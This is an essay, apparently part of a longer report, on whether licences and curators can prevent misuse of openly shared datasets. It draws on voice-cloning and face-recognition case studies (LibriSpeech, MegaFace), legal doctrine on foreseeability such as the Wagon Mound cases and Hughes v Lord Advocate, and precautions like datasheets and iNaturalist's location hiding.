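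If a copyleft licence on volunteers' data worked as intended, a developer would have to publish a voice model trained on that data under a copyleft licence too. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), such licences forbid extra restrictions on derived works, so the developer couldn't add a rule against cloning people's voices without their consent. Copyleft would give something back to the contributors' community, but it would also make the model easier to misuse.

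### The dispute over forbidden purposes

A licence term that forbids particular purposes, such as surveillance or weapons, is a field-of-use restriction. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), like the Open Definition for data, bans such terms, and it also forbids discrimination against any person or group. The initiative explains the ban on field-of-use restrictions mainly on practical grounds, saying it wanted businesses to join in. The free software movement also rejects these restrictions, based on a principle it calls freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

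In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, argues that a licence term against fraud adds nothing where fraud is already a crime. He argues that a term against torture fails because states enforce licences, and a state that tortures will excuse itself. He also expects restrictions to multiply, since people disagree about what is wrong. He supports some medical experiments on animals and some military uses of software, for example, while other programmers would ban both. An operating system combines the work of thousands of people, so if programmers added their own restrictions, its users would have to check every licence before starting a task.

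A little arithmetic shows how quickly this gets out of hand. If a system has n parts, and each has an independent chance q of carrying a licence that forbids a given task, the chance that the task is allowed is

P = (1 − q)ⁿ

With 300 parts and only a 1 per cent chance for each, P is about 0.05. Almost every task would break somebody's licence.

This objection is weaker for datasets. If a few LibriVox readers banned speech synthesis, a curator could drop their chapters and lose almost nothing, whereas an operating system can't run without its kernel. But for the same reason, the ban would hardly affect a speech model trained on the remaining chapters.

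Stallman thinks it is both wrong and useless for developers to control what people do with a general tool, as it would be for a pen maker to control what people write. He suggests that developers instead act on their values by choosing what functions to build. That choice may not exist for a dual-use model, because the function that recreates the voice of a patient with motor neurone disease can also copy a stranger's.

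People who favour restrictions reasonably reply that a licence term can work without a lawsuit. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argues that companies will mostly police themselves to avoid expensive litigation, because their lawyers review the licences of the software the companies use. This argument doesn't apply to fraudsters, who have no legal departments, but some harmful uses aren't fraud. A firm that sells emotion detection to employers, for example, may be acting lawfully and still want to avoid a licence dispute.

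Licences that restrict behaviour have become common. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on the hosting site Hugging Face. Of the almost 650,000 with a licence, 12.1 per cent had one that restricts behaviour and 61.5 per cent had an ordinary open-source licence. The team also ran a website that assembles restrictive licences from 10 compulsory and 15 optional clauses, and people used it to make 308 licences in 14 months. The most popular clauses dealt with deception, breaking the law and malware. The team supports such licences but calls the tools for checking whether anyone obeys them "severely lacking".

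Other programmers have written "ethical source" licences, which forbid, for example, violations of human rights. A forerunner, the JSON licence of 2002, required people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". In the talk that Brockmeier reports, Fontana called these licences "principled, but misdirected". He sympathised with developers who see people doing bad things with their software, can't pass laws, and turn to the one legal tool they know.

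### Testing a ban on voice cloning

If LibriVox had dropped its public domain rule in 2007 and released new recordings under a licence that forbade imitating a person's voice without consent, this would have stopped models like Arata and Kurihara's only if several conditions had all been met.

LibriVox could have banned a specific use only if it had foreseen it. A broad ban on "harmful use" wouldn't have required foresight, but a speech researcher could honestly have believed that it didn't apply to their work. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) discusses licences that let the licensor add restrictions later, "based on circumstances as they unfold". Such licences suit contributors who can't predict what AI will do. But developers may not want to spend years building on material whose terms can change, and a new restriction doesn't remove the copies and models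 they already have.

Each party would then have had to pass the term on, from LibriVox to a curator, from one curator to another, and finally to a model's users. Such terms often get lost. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of 1.6 million models with those of the applications built on them, and found that developers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5 per cent of the steps from model to application. The loss is also hard to notice, because *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare their training data in the standard field.

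Somebody would also have had to enforce the licence. Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers may have no copyright in a model's weights, and therefore nothing to license. A contract could replace the licence, but it would bind only people who dealt with the developer. LibriVox's readers would at least have owned copyright in their recordings, but they would still have had to show that a particular model was trained on them and that the training wasn't fair use.

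Stable Diffusion's licence banned using the model to harass or exploit people, but people still used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer of any model had gone to court to enforce terms like these, although some had suspended accounts. San Francisco's city attorney sued websites that misused open models, but did so under California's business law and didn't need the licence.

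The ban might still have influenced companies such as Google and Xiaomi, whose lawyers would probably have advised against using LibriVox for speech synthesis. They could have used other audio, but that can come with restrictions too. Emilia, for example, has a non-commercial licence. Arata and Kurihara's work may well have complied with it, but anyone can download the weights of the model they trained, including people who have never heard of Emilia. A LibriVox ban would most likely have delayed careful developers who had no audio of their own, and fraudsters would have waited a little longer for a good free model.

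### Creative Commons on faces

Creative Commons, which writes the licences, acknowledged their limits in *Use and Fair Use*, published in March 2019, the day after NBC News reported on IBM's face dataset. It said that it had designed the licences to solve one problem, "unlocking restrictive copyright", and that copyright "is not a good tool" for protecting privacy, regulating surveillance or settling research ethics. It left these issues to public policy and the norms of the people who share work online.

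Harvey also blames the way curators used the licences. The paper that announced YFCC100M called the photographs "free and legal to use", which omits the conditions most photographers had set. He sees another problem in the attribution rule. Curators of face data break the licence if they omit names, but if they include them, they attach real names to biometric data, which privacy law may forbid. This problem is narrower than he suggests, because the licence requires the photographer's name and the face usually belongs to somebody else. It fully applies only to self-portraits. Still, obeying the licence could make a face dataset more intrusive.

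In June 2025 Creative Commons proposed another approach, CC signals, as a way for the holder of a collection to tell AI developers what it expects in return for using the collection. The draft offered four requests: credit, support for the holder, support for the wider commons, and openness of the resulting AI system. That December, Creative Commons helped add a contribution option to Really Simple Licensing, a standard that websites can use to publish terms for AI crawlers. The signals depend largely on developers' goodwill. They also cannot express "not for surveillance", so a company that credited the photographers, made a donation and published its face recogniser could meet every request.

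Stefano Maffulli, who used to run the Open Source Initiative, has surveyed the many competing schemes of this kind. In *AIAL v2 (was AI-MIT) discussion* (Maffulli, 2026), he replied to a developer who wanted a new licence mainly to get credit. He doubted that a copyright licence could achieve all of the developer's aims, or perhaps any of them.

### How owners say no in DataComp

A new signal helps only if curators look for it. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied refusals that people had already expressed. They examined CommonPool, DataComp's raw collection of 12.8 billion pairs of web image addresses and captions. It was too big to study whole, so they used the English part of two official samples, from which they could download about 4.8 million and 47.7 million images. They searched captions, text inside the images and camera metadata for copyright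 notices, labelled 955 images by hand for watermarks, and read the rules of the 50 websites that supplied the most images.

| Sign of ownership or refusal | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Copyright notice in the caption, image or camera data | 2.6% of images, or about 122 million in the full collection |
| Watermark | 11% of the hand-labelled images |
| Website terms that forbid scraping | 60% of images from the top 50 sites |
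| Website terms that allow only personal, research or non-commercial use | 33% of images from the top 50 sites |

These figures don't give a rate of compliance, because the study covers only images that got into the collection, not those that the curators or earlier crawlers left out after an owner refused. A copyright notice also identifies an owner who may not object to AI, and a website's ban on scraping may express the company's wishes rather than the photographer's. Many apparent refusals seem to have had no effect, but nobody knows what share of all refusals they represent.

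Robots.txt is the one signal here that software can easily read, but it failed for a different reason. Among images from sites whose file mentioned GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, 93 per cent came from sites that blocked it completely. Among images from sites with a rule for unnamed visitors, only 4 per cent came from sites that blocked all of those visitors. CommonPool's users download the images themselves with software that doesn't identify itself as GPTBot, so a rule against GPTBot doesn't stop it. Some owners also seem to have changed their files after the crawl, but the list of addresses still directs new visitors to their sites.

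Watermarks stay attached to the picture, but software often fails to detect them correctly. The best of the four detectors that Lee and colleagues tested on web images found 59 per cent of the watermarked ones, and about half of the images it flagged had no watermark. A curator who wanted to respect every watermark could not yet do so automatically.

People who own a work often don't control the signal that developers check. A LibriVox reader, for example, can't edit the Internet Archive's robots.txt. Lee and colleagues therefore call for a shared way for owners to express consent, and favour asking people to opt in.

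### Licences with a gatekeeper

Some communities have chosen not to open their data to everyone. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 people in ten days in 2018 and used it to build a speech recogniser. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, Te Hiku is the data's caretaker rather than its owner. Applicants must respect Māori values, use the data only in ways the speakers agreed to, and pass benefits back to Māori. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that no other organisation had yet used the licence and that doubts remained about whether anyone could enforce it.

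Legal researchers at the University of Pretoria later developed the Nwulite Obodo licence, whose Igbo name refers to raising up a community. It gives users in African and other developing countries easier terms, while users elsewhere are expected to share benefits with the communities that supplied the data. Neither licence meets the Open Source Definition, because Kaitiakitanga limits the purposes of use and Nwulite Obodo treats groups of people differently. No court appears to have tested either licence.

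Volunteers are best protected when somebody can refuse to hand over the data. *Don't Trust the Label* advises rights holders to back up a restrictive licence with a contract or with gated access, which means releasing data only to users who identify themselves and accept conditions. This is hard to do under an open-source licence, because the Open Source Definition rules out terms that require users to click "I agree".

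Restricting access to a dataset protects only that dataset. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours that it classified as Māori. That was more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign. Te Hiku could withhold the recordings it had collected with careful consent, but it could not stop others from training models on Māori speech from other sources.

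### Harms that need other laws

Copyright is most useful against copying. It can help a programmer whose code a tool reproduces at length, or a photographer whose pictures a curator redistributes without credit. It may also help authors get paid, if courts decide that training needs permission. The Wikimedia Foundation's brief in the OpenAI case relies on a claim of copying where a chatbot retrieves and reuses an article.

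A wedding guest whose face is in a dataset usually can't rely on copyright, which belongs to the photographer, but may have a claim under privacy law. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect measurements of a person's face, regardless of the photograph's licence, and lets that person sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, depending on how culpable the company was. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the web. The ban covers services like Clearview AI's, but may not cover a research collection in which nobody is identified.

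If somebody clones a LibriVox reader's voice, the useful law for the reader is likeness law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice, including simulations of it. It also covers people who distribute software whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person without permission. The software rule probably doesn't apply to general speech models, because they have many other purposes. CC0's waiver of publicity rights may weaken a contributor's claim if the waiver covers words the contributor never spoke.

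Contracts work well for data that the holder can still withhold, such as Te Hiku's speech recordings or the precise locations of rare orchids. Niantic could have promised Pokémon Go players that nobody would use their scans for military positioning, and required any buyer to promise the same. Niantic's promise would have bound the company even if the players had no copyright claim.

A mother tricked by a cloned voice into sending £5,000 has no copyright at stake and no contract with the model's developer. The fraudster can be prosecuted if the police can find him, and banks can delay suspicious payments. Safety rules could require developers to test a voice model for impersonation and add safeguards before releasing it. These rules would apply whether the model was trained on LibriVox, podcasts or a company's private recordings.

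## What a curator could have foreseen

LibriVox would have had to foresee voice cloning to ban it in 2007. Curators usually know the research field far better than volunteers do, so the complaint that they should have foreseen a use is more serious when made against them, though it is also very easy to make in hindsight.

An outcome is foreseeable if a reasonable person in a given position, with the knowledge then available, would have seen that kind of outcome as at least a risk worth thinking about. This doesn't depend on what a curator actually foresaw, since careless people overlook dangers that any colleague would have noticed. The outcome must be much more than possible, because almost anything is possible, but it need not be probable. House fires are foreseeable, although most houses never burn down. A high risk can also be unforeseeable. A haemophiliac who took clotting factor made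 from thousands of Americans' blood plasma in 1980 ran a high risk of catching HIV, but nobody could have foreseen it, because doctors first described AIDS in 1981.

### The description problem

Whether somebody could have foreseen an event depends on how one describes it. Doctors in 1980 knew that clotting factor could transmit hepatitis, so they could have foreseen that the treatment might cause a dangerous infection. They could not have foreseen HIV, although that was the infection many patients got.

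"Someone will misuse this" is foreseeable for every dataset, including a list of Welsh rivers. "A model will clone a stranger's voice from three seconds of audio" was foreseeable to hardly anyone in 2005. Somewhere between them lies "someone will use synthetic speech to pass as another person". Each detailed description implies the vaguer ones, so for any dataset

P(someone misuses it) ≥ P(someone imitates a voice with it) ≥ P(someone clones a stranger from three seconds with it).

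An accuser can always raise the probability by describing the harm more vaguely, and a curator can always lower it by adding details.

Lawyers have complained for more than a century that foreseeability depends on how an accident is described. *Foreseeability Conventions* (John Witt and Morgan Savige, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Clarence Morris, who observed that a detailed official description makes an accident unforeseeable and a general one makes it foreseeable, with "no authoritative guide" for choosing between them. Witt and Savige agree that the concept has no fixed meaning, but they think it works because courts have settled on conventions for describing what happened. In 1959, for example, a badly moored ship broke loose in Buffalo and hit another ship, and the two jammed in a drawbridge and flooded the city for miles upstream. Judge Henry Friendly asked whether people with property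 along the river were foreseeable victims of a loose ship, rather than whether anyone could have predicted that sequence, and he concluded that they were.

Nobody has settled on such a convention for datasets. A sensible one would pick the description that could have changed what the curator did. "Misuse" is too vague because no particular precaution follows from it. "From three seconds" is too detailed because a warning about voice imitation would be the same if the model needed three minutes.

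### Oil, paraffin and other people's crimes

Judges in negligence cases, where people claim compensation for harm caused by carelessness, have had to decide how closely the harm must match what the defendant could have foreseen. Their reasoning is useful here whether or not anyone could sue a curator.

In October 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf 600 feet away where men were welding. Their manager stopped the work, asked the oil company whose wharf the ship was using if it was safe, and let them carry on. Two days after the spill, molten metal set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co.,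 Ltd* (1961), held that they were therefore not liable in negligence for the fire. They were to blame for the oil clogging the wharf's slipways, but that did not make them liable for a different kind of damage.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords ruled on an accident in Edinburgh. Post Office workmen on a tea break had left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and severely burned him. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The Post Office still lost, because a child who plays with a paraffin lamp may obviously get burned. Lord Reid said that a defendant escapes liability only if the damage differs "in kind" from what was foreseeable.

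This narrows the description problem but doesn't solve it, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a kind. One could have called both the clogged slipways and the burnt wharf "damage from spilled oil". But if voice imitation was foreseeable, the curator isn't excused for failing to foresee that three seconds would be enough.

Shipowners who had lost property in the Sydney fire brought a second case, *The Wagon Mound No. 2* (formally *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty*), and won it in 1966. This time the evidence showed that the ship's engineer ought to have known that such oil could catch fire on water, though only in very exceptional circumstances. Lord Reid distinguished "a real risk" from a mere possibility that would never influence a reasonable person, and held that a reasonable person wouldn't ignore even so small a risk when it was so easy to prevent.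 In the first case, the wharf's owners had little wish to prove that the fire was foreseeable, because their own men had been welding above the oil. Whether a court finds harm foreseeable can therefore depend on who looked for the evidence.

People can be liable for a loss even when someone else's wrongdoing led to it, so a curator may not escape responsibility by arguing that the fraudster, not the dataset, caused the loss. In the first *Wagon Mound* judgment, available on BAILII, Viscount Simonds said it would be wrong for people to escape liability for indirect damage if they could reasonably have foreseen the events in between. In 1948 an English court made a decorator pay for jewellery stolen from a house after he left it unlocked to fetch wallpaper. In 1987, however, the House of Lords found the owners of an empty cinema not liable after vandals set it alight and the fire spread, because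 the owners had no reason to know that people were lighting fires there. British courts are generally reluctant to hold people liable for strangers' crimes, but the decorator had taken charge of the house. Most curators have no such relationship with the victims of voice fraud, which affects what they owe the victims but not what they could foresee.

### Foresight in dual-use research

Biologists have argued about this for longer than speech researchers, because an experiment meant to improve a vaccine can also show how to make a virus more dangerous. *Taking Due Care* (2008), by the ethicist Frida Kuhlau and colleagues, proposes five conditions under which life scientists ought to prevent a harm. Preventing it must be within their professional responsibility and ability. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable and greater than the benefits. Others must have no easier way to prevent it.

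Kuhlau and colleagues concluded from these criteria that it is too much to ask biologists to prevent bioterrorism, but reasonable to ask them to consider the harmful implications of their own research. They limit this responsibility to harm that is foreseeable and highly probable, which is more lenient than Lord Reid's standard, under which a very unlikely fire was enough for liability. Their limit also brings back the description problem, because criminals somewhere are now practically certain to use cloned voices, but it is rarely probable that a particular dataset will make the difference to any fraud.

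### Why the past looks obvious

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgement of what was likely. He gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, listed four possible endings, and asked how probable each had been. One group didn't learn the ending. He told each of the other four groups that a different ending had happened. Students who hadn't learned the ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21 to 38 per cent among students told that the Gurkhas had won.

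In a second experiment, people who knew the ending had to answer as if they didn't. In a third, they had to guess the answers of students who didn't know it. Both groups overestimated how likely the ending would have seemed without that knowledge. Anyone now judging a curator's 2014 decision is in the same position as the people in the third experiment, and trying to be fair is not enough to remove the bias.

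One partial remedy is to use only evidence from before the decision. The selection of that evidence is still biased by hindsight, because people who know about voice cloning look for early warnings of it. They find the article that predicted it and skip the many others that predicted harms that never happened.

A fair test therefore starts by defining the harm. For voice datasets, the harm is impersonating someone with synthetic speech, and for face datasets, it is identifying someone without their consent. One can then judge, from what the curators wrote and what had already been published, whether people in their position would have seen a real risk that their dataset would make that harm easier to cause.

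### LibriVox and LibriSpeech

When McGuire started LibriVox in August 2005, he announced it as an experiment in getting volunteers to bring old books to life through podcasting. He did not mention any possible misuse, though newspapers had already reported on imitated voices. In 1999 William Arkin wrote in the *Washington Post* that a scientist at Los Alamos had used ten minutes of an American general's speech to fake a recording of him announcing a coup. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported on AT&T software that could copy a person's voice after 10 to 40 hours of studio recording.

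Someone who followed the news closely could have known that machines might imitate people. But McGuire was organising an audiobook project, not building speech technology, and nothing in those stories suggested that amateur readings of *Walden* would help anyone imitate a stranger. The harm was possible, but he could not reasonably have foreseen it. The 2007 notice shows he did foresee that people might use the recordings in ways the readers disliked, but that is a different kind of harm.

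Panayotov and his colleagues presented LibriSpeech in April 2015 as a corpus for speech recognition and didn't discuss misuse. They had much more reason than McGuire to know about synthetic voices. In 2010 Junichi Yamagishi and colleagues had described making thousands of synthetic voices from corpora that other people had collected for speech recognition. Researchers had been using synthetic speech to fool voice-login systems since 1999, and a survey of such attacks appeared in early 2015. LibriSpeech has about 23 minutes of speech per reader, based on figures in *ParsVoice* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Faili and Shakery, 2025). It comes with a file that matches each reader's number to a name or pseudonym.

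A speech researcher in 2015 could therefore have foreseen the harm of voice imitation. It is less clear that LibriSpeech made it noticeably more likely. The recordings were already free to download, the published worries were mainly about fooling machines rather than people's relatives, and the audio wasn't very good for synthesis. The risk looks small. The curators could have mentioned it in one sentence, but it isn't obvious that doing so would have prevented anything.

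The excuse that curators could not have foreseen the harm soon weakened. In their 2018 voice-cloning paper, Jia and colleagues at Google named impersonation without consent as a possible misuse and checked that software could tell their synthetic voices from real ones. Five of them helped to make LibriTTS in 2019. Those curators had foreseen the harm, so there is no need to ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen. In August 2019, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that criminals had imitated a chief executive's voice and tricked a British energy company into paying them €220,000.

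### Yahoo's photographs and MegaFace

Yahoo released its 100 million Flickr photographs and videos in June 2014. In *YFCC100M*, Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015) explain the choice at length in terms of copyright, reproducible research and equal access to data. They name face recognition among the "cornerstone challenges" the collection might help with, and they planned to add outlines of faces. Their software had found people in more than 11 million of the photographs, and nearly half of all the photographs came with a location. They discuss the photographers' rights but say nothing about the people in the photographs. The paper came out after the release, so it doesn't prove what anyone at Yahoo was thinking in June 2014, but the omission is even harder to explain because they had more time to think.

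Identifying strangers by their faces was a familiar worry by then. In 2011 Alessandro Acquisti, Ralph Gross and Fred Stutzman photographed students on an American campus and used face recognition software to match about a third of them to their Facebook profiles. In October 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, advised companies to get people's express consent before using face recognition to identify them to strangers. A reasonable person at Yahoo Labs could have foreseen this kind of harm. The best defence is that the collection was general, with far more landscapes and buildings than a face dataset would need, and that anyone could already look at the photographs on Flickr.

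That defence doesn't apply to MegaFace. The Washington group's first paper about it, also called *MegaFace*, appeared in May 2015, less than a year after Yahoo's release. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015), a longer version published that December, said that many applications need identification at "planetary scale", meaning finding one face among billions. Its example was the police search for the Boston marathon bomber, in which face recognition had failed. The group built the dataset to "drive the development" of algorithms that could do better. Methods that scored above 95 per cent on the older standard test found the right person among a million other faces only 35 to 75 per cent of the time.

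Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues mention privacy as a reason why companies couldn't publish their own, larger photo collections. They evidently knew that people might object to the release of their faces, and treated the Creative Commons licences as having settled this for Flickr. They don't discuss misuse. Their examples include catching a bomber and a phone that unlocks only for its owner, which are arguably good uses. But tracking down a protester requires the same capability as catching a bomber, and they set out to improve that capability. They could have foreseen the harm without knowing which police forces or companies would download the data. Of the four releases from before 2018, this is the one where the harm was most obvious at the time.

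Events after the 2015 release count only in judging later decisions, including each decision to enlarge the dataset or keep distributing it. In February 2016 the Russian company NTechLab, whose algorithm had done best on one of MegaFace's two test sets, launched FindFace, an app for matching photographs of strangers to social media profiles. Within months people were using it to find and harass women who had appeared in pornography. In 2017 the Washington group released a much bigger version of MegaFace for training. In-Q-Tel, whose researchers had helped publish Yahoo's collection, was among those that downloaded MegaFace, according to Harvey's *MegaFace*.

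### What changes when curators name the risk

In September 2026, *BanglaKontho* (Maruf, 2026) presented 20 hours of Bangla audiobook recordings by a single professional narrator. Maruf foresaw harmful uses of the recordings, and downloaders must accept an agreement that forbids voice cloning for impersonation, fraud and synthetic political content. The narrator consented to the release, and Maruf recommends that developers put inaudible watermarks in the speech their models generate.

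The harm was also much more immediate than in 2015. Maruf trained a model on one person's recordings, and such a model reproduces that person's voice. Listeners rated its naturalness 4.46 out of 5, against 4.90 for the real recordings. Maruf left the narrator's name out of the dataset but admits that people could still recognise the voice. Some of the protections are for the publishers. The clips are shuffled so that nobody can reassemble a book, and the promise to remove clips on request is addressed to the books' rights holders, not to the narrator.

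Such warnings have become common. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues list impersonation, fraud, deceptive synthetic media and disinformation as potential misuses of ParsVoice, their 2,200 hours of Persian audiobooks. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Turkish speech system built for a company that sells it, lists fraud, harassment and disinformation. One reason is that the risk is now widely known. Another is that ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language-technology conferences, asks in a checklist whether a paper discusses potential risks. A sentence about fraud may therefore have been included only to satisfy the checklist.

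Naming the risk seems to have affected how ParsVoice was released more than how it was collected. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues restrict the audio to non-commercial research under gated access. But they took it from a public Iranian audiobook site, relying on a provision of Iranian copyright law that allows quotation. They advise anyone who deploys a cloned voice to get the speaker's consent, but their ethics section doesn't mention asking the narrators for consent. About 40 per cent of the audiobooks didn't name a narrator, so they used software to group the recordings by voice and gave each voice a number. To show that the dataset works, they also trained a voice-cloning model on it.

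Saygili and colleagues changed more, publishing captions for their 2,398 hours of real speech but not the audio, releasing recordings only of artificial voices, and keeping the model's weights private. A customer who wants a high-quality clone must read out a random sentence within 15 minutes, and software compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. In their tests, this check wrongly accepted 0.45 per cent of impostors. But they acknowledge that "instant" clones, which need as little as three seconds of audio, require only the user's statement that the speaker agreed. A fraudster would presumably choose the instant clone. They don't yet watermark the output.

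It is hard to know how much of this came from worry about misuse. A company has commercial reasons to keep its weights private, and copyright is reason enough to leave out the audio from other people's videos. Finding out would require comparing similar datasets with and without risk statements, or asking curators what they would have done without that worry. In these three cases the curators mostly added conditions for later users, and only Maruf reports getting the recorded person's consent to the release. The statements do affect later arguments, because a curator who has listed fraud in the ethics section can't say that it was unforeseeable. Panayotov, by contrast, could say that hardly anyone in 2015 was thinking about cloned voices on the telephone.

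## Whether curators should have a duty to foresee misuse

A harm can be foreseeable without everyone who could foresee it having a duty to look for it. A pedestrian who notices a loose roof tile can see that it might fall on someone, but inspecting the roof is the owner's job. The case for giving curators a similar job runs as follows:

1. Curators make choices that affect how easily other people can misuse a dataset.
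2. They know more than contributors about what a model trained on it might do.
3. Contributors rely on them.
4. Some precautions are cheap.
5. Anyone in that position should look for serious, foreseeable misuse before acting.
6. So curators should assess foreseeable misuse before they release a dataset.

Curators' choices matter, though plentiful substitutes reduce how much harm any one curator can prevent. For speech, it is often nearly true that the recordings were already free and somebody else would have compiled them. But curators add something, or nobody would download their datasets. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined 41 datasets and models derived from three well-known collections of faces and pedestrians, and found that 21 of the 41 made possible a new application that raised ethical concerns. One of the three collections,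 DukeMTMC, was video from Duke University's campus for tracking people across several cameras. Other researchers cropped out the individual figures to make a test of whether software can recognise the same person again. This version became much more widely used than the original, although a program could apparently do the cropping, which took far less work than filming a campus.

The second premise seems to assume that curators can predict AI. Jassi Pannu, who studies biosecurity at Johns Hopkins, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that people have repeatedly failed to predict AI's capabilities. That may make a duty to foresee misuse sound unfair, but curators can fulfill a duty to look for misuse without predicting it correctly, just as a doctor who examines a patient carefully and misses a rare disease has done what she should. Pannu thinks uncertainty about the worst outcomes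 is a reason to prepare for them. The premise also only compares curators with contributors, so it doesn't require curators to predict AI reliably. It is weakest for a small project whose curator is just the volunteer who owns the spreadsheet.

The third premise is false as worded. Most of LibriVox's readers had never heard of Panayotov, so they can't have relied on him. But they did depend on his choices, as people who cross a bridge depend on an engineer they couldn't name. The wedding guests in MegaFace also depended on curators they didn't know, and so does the mother who loses £5,000 to a cloned voice, even though she gave nothing to any dataset. The argument works better if its third premise says that people who could be hurt by misuse depend on curators' choices and can do little to protect themselves.

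Assessing misuse early enough can change the dataset itself, which is the best reply to the objection that easy precautions may achieve nothing. An ethics statement won't deter a fraudster, but a curator who thinks about impersonation before release can leave out the file that links voices to names, and one who thinks about poachers can round off the coordinates. Both steps take little effort, but they are almost useless once people have copies of the original data.

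Someone could accept all this and still reject the fifth premise, arguing that the fraudster is the wrongdoer and that people who give data away have already done more than their share. But a fraudster's guilt doesn't cancel other people's duties, just as the thief's guilt didn't excuse the decorator who left the house unlocked. The concern about burdening people who share data is more serious. If releasing data becomes risky or tedious, small groups will stop first, and companies with private data will benefit. That is a good reason to ask more of a well-funded laboratory than of a volunteer, and more where the possible harm is greater.

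### Five possible duties

Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to assess. People who say that curators should "act responsibly" may mean any of five duties.

| Duty | What the curator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Records where the data came from, what it contains and what it is for | People who build new datasets from it often drop the record |
| Assess | Asks before release who could misuse the data, and how | Depends on what the curator knows |
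| Warn contributors | Tells people about foreseeable uses before they give | Comes too late for anything people have already given |
| Gate access | Checks who wants the data and makes them accept conditions | Shuts out some honest users, and fails if the data is public elsewhere |
| Monitor or withdraw | Follows how people use the data, and corrects or removes it | Can't recall copies |

The duty to warn volunteers and the duty to document and assess a dataset can fall on different organisations. LibriVox can warn volunteers before they record a chapter. Xiaomi compiled Libriheavy from finished recordings, so it would have had to track down 6,736 readers to warn them. But Xiaomi, unlike LibriVox, could document and assess the dataset it had made.

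Assessing a dataset for possible misuse may not lead to any further action. For example, a curator could consider a list of Welsh rivers in good faith for an hour, conclude that it is harmless, and publish it without conditions.

### Datasheets, conference rules and hidden orchids

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the best-known method of documenting a dataset. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves. Curators answer questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Several of these questions bear directly on misuse, including whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for, whether the people in it consented, and how users will learn that a version is obsolete.

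Gebru and colleagues tell curators to read all the questions before collecting any data, and oppose filling in the answers automatically, because they want curators to change their plans if an answer is troubling. They found that product teams at two large technology companies tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so they spread those questions among the others. They also reworded questions that people could answer with a yes or no.

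"Datasheets for Datasets" acknowledges that curators can't anticipate every misuse, that a datasheet always takes time, and that what it reveals may expose an organisation to legal risk. That risk gives the curators with the most to disclose the most reason to write a vague datasheet.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, uses a checklist to ask authors whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as scraped datasets. The conference recognises that effective safeguards are difficult and asks authors to make an honest effort. Authors may also answer no and explain why, so they have to consider misuse but don't have to restrict access. The checklist doesn't apply to people who release datasets without submitting a paper.

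iNaturalist goes further by withholding part of the data. For species whose conservation status makes exposure risky, it replaces the public coordinates with a random point inside a rectangle measuring 0.2 degrees on each side. That is about 22 kilometres from north to south and, at London's latitude, 14 from east to west, which leaves a poacher some 300 square kilometres to search. iNaturalist also hides the exact date, because otherwise one could match the orchid to the other plants that the same person photographed that afternoon. Members can hide the location of any other sighting themselves, and can share the true position with people they trust.

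Hiding the exact locations protects the sites while leaving the photograph, the species and the rough location available to everyone. But a conservation group that needs to know whether a new road would destroy the orchids may have to ask each observer for the exact locations. Hiding also does little for species that nobody wants to collect, so iNaturalist's volunteer curators can turn it off for them.

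### When a precaution is worth its cost

American lawyers have a simple rule for deciding how much care people owe. In 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that he should have been aboard during working hours, and stated the general principle. A precaution is owed if

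B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

Read literally, the rule demands too much, because few precautions remove a risk entirely. If a precaution prevents only a share s of the expected harm, the condition is

B < s × P × L.

B must also include costs to other people, such as the student who can't get the data because nobody answers her application.

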